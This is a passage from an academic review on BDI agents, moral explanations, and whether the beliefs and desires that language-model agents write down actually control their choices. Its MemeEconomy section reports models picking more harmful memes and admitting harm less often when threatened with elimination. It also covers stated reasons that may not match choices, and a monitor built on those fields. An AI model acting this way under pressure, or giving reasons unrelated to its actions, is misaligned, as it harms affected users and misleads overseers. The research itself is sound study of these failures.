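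A test of moral explanations should therefore vary the decision and the explanation separately. Otherwise, approval of the decision could be mistaken for approval of the explanation. The test should also ask people why they gave their ratings, as Starr and her co-authors did. Someone who assigns a robot no blame may think that it acted well, or that blaming a robot makes no sense.

The work closest to explicit ethical deliberation, *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), tested a shopping robot. The robot's user wants a pair of glasses and a watch but has given it enough money for only one. It could steal the second item, but its rule against stealing has priority over its rule to get everything the user wants, so it buys only the glasses. If the user asks why it didn't bring everything, it answers that doing so would have broken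 a more important rule. On request, it describes how it would have taken the other item, which rule that would have broken, and which violation is worse.

In an evaluation with human judges, these answers did better than those of simpler variants on how intelligible the robot was, how well people felt they could model it, and how far they trusted it to follow norms in a principled way. The answers were also faithful, because they came from the same rules that had determined the robot's behaviour. However, most people already agree that a robot shouldn't shoplift, and the robot's only reason for ranking theft as worse than going without the watch is the priority that somebody gave the rule.

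None of these experiments on moral decisions appears to have used a working BDI agent. The shopping robot uses a planner that minimises the penalty for breaking its rules, and the participants in the trolley study only read a story. The early training studies did use explanations from working BDI agents, but those explanations weren't about moral disagreements, and nobody seems to have tested ones that were.

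A researcher could test this with two versions of the care robot, one that ranks patients' sleep first and one that ranks battery use first. Both would page Kim at midnight, and each would explain why. Participants would then predict whether, on a night when no nurse was available, the robot would take a short route past the bedrooms or a longer one through an empty wing. Those who had understood the explanation would expect the first robot to take the long route and the second to take the short one. If their trust was warranted, they would also be less willing to leave sleeping patients in the second robot's care, however much they liked its explanation.

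## Does the model fit agents built on language models?

The experiment with two care robots assumes that each robot's ranking decides what it does. This is a safe assumption about a BDI program, but many newer agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such an agent can also report that it put patients' sleep first, and the report may have nothing to do with its choice. How far we can rely on it depends on what the words "belief", "desire" and "intention" refer to. Researchers apply them to language models in three ways:

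| Use | Example | Do the named states control the action? |
|---|---|---|
| A BDI program calls a language model for part of its work | The model turns a patient's remark into a belief | Yes, although the model may have supplied a false belief |
| A language model fills in fields named "belief", "desire" and "intention" | The model writes a belief and a desire, then names its choice | Uncertain: the text may influence the choice or merely accompany it |
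| An observer describes a model's behaviour | A researcher infers a belief from the model's answers | No, although the description may help to predict the action |

### A BDI program that calls a language model

Agiollo and Omicini describe recent systems in which a language model turns a person's request into a goal for a BDI agent and puts the agent's explanations into everyday language. The agent still finds its plan by purely symbolic processing. ChatBDI also uses a language model as the interface between people and agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes it as an extension of the BDI design based on Jason.

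Suppose the care robot worked this way and Mr Hale told it, "Those tablets gave me a rash last year." The language model could turn his remark into the belief that he is allergic to them. The context condition of the delivery plan would fail, and the robot would not offer him the tablets. If the model instead produced the belief that he dislikes them, the robot would deliver them. The belief controls the action in both cases. A nurse who read the robot's beliefs could spot the mistake, but she could not learn from them why the model misread his remark.

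The explanations need checking too. If the robot's record shows that it paged Kim to save battery, a language model that rephrases this politely might add that the robot was concerned for sleeping patients. Mr Hale would then hear a false reason even though the record was accurate.

A BDI program can also treat a learned model's output as advice. In a system by Montagna and colleagues, which Agiollo and Omicini include in their survey, a Jason agent receives suggested actions as beliefs and decides whether to follow them or rely on knowledge that human experts wrote. The suggestions come from a decision tree, not a language model, but a hospital could use the same arrangement to make its allergy rule override a language model's suggestions.

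Other designs give the model more control. *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes agents whose developers write plans in restricted natural language. A model determines whether the agent's beliefs satisfy a plan's context condition by checking whether the condition follows from them. If the condition is "a pharmacist has checked these tablets" and the agent believes "these tablets came from the pharmacy", the model might wrongly accept the plan.

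Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI or similar agents, and 50 of them use language models. Most concern how an agent represents its beliefs or plans its actions. None uses machine learning for option generation, the step in which an agent works out what it could do given its beliefs and intentions. This matters for ethics because an agent cannot choose a kinder option it never considers. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that a language model could generate options and a symbolic program could check whether each is valid.

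The survey's 50 papers include some on agents whose developers never mention BDI, as long as the agents' parts correspond to it. For example, a written description of the world can count as a set of beliefs. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which adds language-model calls to the BDI platform ASTRA, reports that few people have combined language models and BDI inside an established agent toolkit.

### What a structured record adds

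A language model can also write a full record of beliefs, desires and intentions. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard form for such records. This form is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them.

A simple record might list the care robot's belief that Mr Hale is in pain, its desire to relieve him and its intention to page Kim. A record that uses the ontology can also show that the belief motivated the desire and that the intention fulfils the desire. It can include what justified each state and when each began and ended. An investigator could then ask what the robot believed at midnight or which belief led to a particular desire.

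Zuppiroli and colleagues tested the ontology on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 13 small problems about everyday tasks. They ran each problem with and without the ontology in the prompt. Nine problems tested whether the model noticed contradictions, and the ontology helped in two. In one example, GPT-4o recognised either way that a person at home cannot check into a hotel, but it objected to buying water filters at work only when given the ontology. That objection is doubtful, since people can order filters from their desks.

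In the other four problems, GPT-4o had to produce a record in the ontology's terms. In one, a person's banking app notifies her that Ghadeh has requested $250. The record leads from the notification to a belief, a desire to pay and an intention to pay. It is easy to follow, although in one line the intention triggers the process that produced it. Zuppiroli and colleagues call the experiment a proof of feasibility, partly because it does not separate the effect of the ontology from that of the prompt's wording.

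The ontology does not determine whether the record controls any actions. GPT-4o wrote its record about an imagined person, and no program acted on it. Zuppiroli and colleagues also connect the ontology to SEMAS, a platform that carries out a rule's actions when a belief matches the rule's trigger and the rule's other conditions hold, so removing the belief would stop the action. The ontology also does not enforce Bratman's demand for consistency, because it lets an agent hold incompatible intentions and leaves another program to detect the conflict.

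Some simulations do use a language model's beliefs and desires to generate actions. Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Blueprint to Reality*, simulated older people deciding whether to join collective projects. When they removed the BDI part of the design, the rate of cooperation fell by 71.6%, so that part as a whole affected what the agents did. But it also gave the language model information about the current situation, and cooperation may have fallen because the model lost that information.

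### Choosing memes under pressure

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece can depend on the earlier ones, so a belief it writes first can influence the intention it writes later. The belief can also help rationalize a choice the model would have made anyway. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents wrote in such fields with what they chose.

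Each agent in the simulation runs on a language model and plays an investor in internet memes. In every round, it reads a news article and an online discussion about a real event, then picks a meme and a community to post it in. It earns "karma", which represents other users' approval. The study classes some memes as harmful, for example because they contain slurs, mock a disability or present a false claim about a public figure as fact. The agents don't see these labels, but they read a warning in their prompt that edgy or offensive memes have a 30% chance of removal, which lowers their karma.

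A harmful meme has half the expected return of a harmless funny meme with the same base karma, *b*. In the right community, a meme gains 6*b*, but a harmful one loses 4*b* if it is removed. The expected return of a harmful meme is therefore 0.7 × 6*b* − 0.3 × 4*b* = 3*b*.

Without pressure, the agent must raise its balance from 15,000 to 25,000. Under pressure, the target is 50,000, the agent has already lost karma, and the prompt blames its losses on cautious play. The prompt also warns that the agent faces elimination if its balance falls to 10,000. In both conditions, it fills in three fields:

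- Belief: what happened, how people are reacting and which memes fit the event
- Desire: its priority (karma, ethical compliance or avoiding risk) and how much risk it accepts
- Intention: its chosen meme and community, with its reasoning

Sakib and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, Gemini, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen series. Under pressure, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average. To measure acknowledgement of harm, the researchers counted how many of these choices came with at least one of 30 warning words in the belief field. Acknowledgement fell in nine models and rose in one, Gemma3-27B. The table gives results for five of the ten:

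| Model | Harmful choices, without → with pressure | Harmful choices with a warning word, without → with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 39% → 61% | 100% → 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% → 45% | 100% → 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31% → 58% | 100% → 90% |
| Mistral Large | 38% → 55% | 55% → 31% |
| Gemma3-27B | 72% → 85% | 29% → 39% |

Sakib and colleagues conclude that leading models stop admitting the harm when their survival in the game is at stake, but they measure this crudely, by counting warning words. These include "edgy", "dark" and "removal", so an agent that praises a joke as edgy or worries about losing karma counts as acknowledging harm. The program also finds the words inside longer ones, so "urban" counts because it contains "ban". The researchers sorted 380 of the supposedly harmful choices by hand and judged 152 harmful and 228 merely edgy.

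The researchers also asked models directly whether each of 92 memes from the game was harmful, and the answer was yes for 81. In the game under pressure, the belief field contained a warning word for only 49 of the same memes. Some of the gap may come from the different question, since the printed instructions for that field are about which memes fit the event, not whether any are harmful. The intention field has a box for acknowledging risk, and agents ticked it *more* often under pressure. The researchers suggest that the box captures willingness to accept risk.

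Another comparison tests more directly whether the written concern controls the choice. Three of the models played the same rounds as advisers to a client instead of investing for themselves. As advisers, they acknowledged concerns 12.6 points more often on average, but they also recommended harmful memes 9.1 points more often, so naming a concern evidently did not restrain them.

The agents' stated desires don't fully explain their choices either. Under pressure, models named karma as their priority from the first round, but in a separate experiment, telling agents to maximise karma did not alone make them choose harmful memes more often. Adding a threat of elimination, even in calm language, raised the rate from 29.6% to 38.8%.

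Pressure made harmful choices more common even without the fields. It raised the rate for GPT-5.1 by 15.6 points without them and 21.7 points with them, and the rate for Gemini 3 Flash by about 19 points either way.

Sakib and colleagues say they treat the fields as "behavioral probes rather than ground-truth cognition", because language models often make up justifications afterwards. A fall in acknowledgement is a change in what the model writes, and the model may still recognise the harm. In places they go further, for example by claiming that pressure changes what a model wants but not what it sees.

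They also trained a small model to read the fields and block harmful posts. It made the right decision 97.5% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the best model without this training. But the trained model's input included the label that marked a meme as harmful, and that label determined the right decision, so the score is weak evidence that the fields would help a monitor that had to recognise harm without it.

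### Describing a model as if it had beliefs

An observer can attribute *as if* beliefs, in Dennett's sense, to a language model without asking it to write any down. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well such beliefs predict a model's outputs. They found the description useful for highly capable models, and it generally predicted outputs better for models with greater overall capability.

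*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that this kind of usefulness is at least good evidence that a system really has beliefs and desires. A standard objection is that language models may give inconsistent answers to different people or prompts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people attribute to them. Even if a model's words refer to things in the world, the model may not mean anything by them.

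We can use such descriptions for prediction without settling this dispute, but they can become outdated quickly. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), changing the context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that condemns lying to patients in one conversation might therefore lie to them in another. In a BDI program, the belief that lying is wrong remains until something removes it. A programmer can remove that belief to see what changes, whereas revising a description of a language model doesn't change the model.

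### Should ethical reasons stay in a symbolic program?

The case for symbolic components is that people can inspect and change the reasons that control a choice. If a hospital's rule about allergies is a line in a program, a nurse can read it and a developer can use a model checker to look for cases where the robot breaks it. In *Engineering the Next Generation of Multi-Agent Systems*, a roadmap from the 2025 EMAS workshop, Rodriguez, Bairy and colleagues make the broader argument that more powerful models alone do not solve long-standing engineering problems, and that developers should build learning and reasoning on verifiable foundations.

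Separating the rules from the model could also make faults easier to fix. EMAS's *Programme* for 2026 includes the Alignment Flywheel, a design by Elias Malomgré and Pieter Simoens. One component, which could be a language model, proposes actions. Another assesses their safety, and a third applies an explicit policy on risk. Developers can then correct many newly discovered failures by updating the safety component, without retraining the one that proposes actions. But the design allows any kind of safety component, including a learned model that nobody can interpret.

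There is some evidence that people find BDI agents easier to follow. In a user study by Margarita Radeva and Rafael Cardoso, listed in the same programme, people played a cooperative cooking game with artificial partners. They found a BDI partner more predictable than partners trained by trial and error with deep reinforcement learning, and its intentions easier to interpret. The study did not include a partner built on a language model, which could have described its intentions in words.

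The case against symbolic components is that they respond only to what somebody has thought to represent. Suppose Mr Hale refuses his tablets because they make him drowsy and his daughter is about to phone. A language model could suggest asking Kim whether the dose can wait an hour. A BDI program might store only "refuses(hale)", which omits his reasons. A language model might also point out that driving at night could wake patients, even if no programmer had listed noise as an effect.

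A program that combines the two can keep some of this flexibility, but the language model may end up making the ethical judgement. Suppose the robot has a rule never to wake a patient without good reason, and a language model decides what counts as one. A nurse could read the rule and the stored belief "good_reason(wake, hale)", but she could not see how the model reached that belief.

Agiollo and Omicini worry that developers will stop using the concepts of belief, goal and intention once a learned model can produce the behaviour they want. They consider these concepts essential to designing agents well. This engineering argument does not show that agents with symbolic components make better ethical choices.

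It would help to compare three agents on the same simulated ward: a hand-written BDI program, a BDI program that calls a language model, and a language model that fills in BDI fields. The simulation would include both situations the programmers had planned for and new ones. Nurses would judge the choices without knowing which agent had made them.

The researchers would also edit each agent's stated reasons before it chose. They could delete the belief that Mr Hale is allergic, for example, or reverse the ranking of sleep and battery use. For the language model, they would change the text in its belief or desire field and then let it write its intention. Sakib and colleagues removed all the fields at once, so their test does not show whether any particular belief or desire influences the choice.

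If such edits changed the language model's choices as reliably as they changed the BDI program's, its written reasons would be more trustworthy, and the case for symbolic components would be weaker. If the edits made little difference, people could not rely on those reasons to control the agent. In the combined program, a nurse could find and correct plainly false beliefs, such as a missed allergy. But if most mistakes came from judgements like "good_reason(wake, hale)", she could read everything the robot believed and still not know why it had woken Hale.
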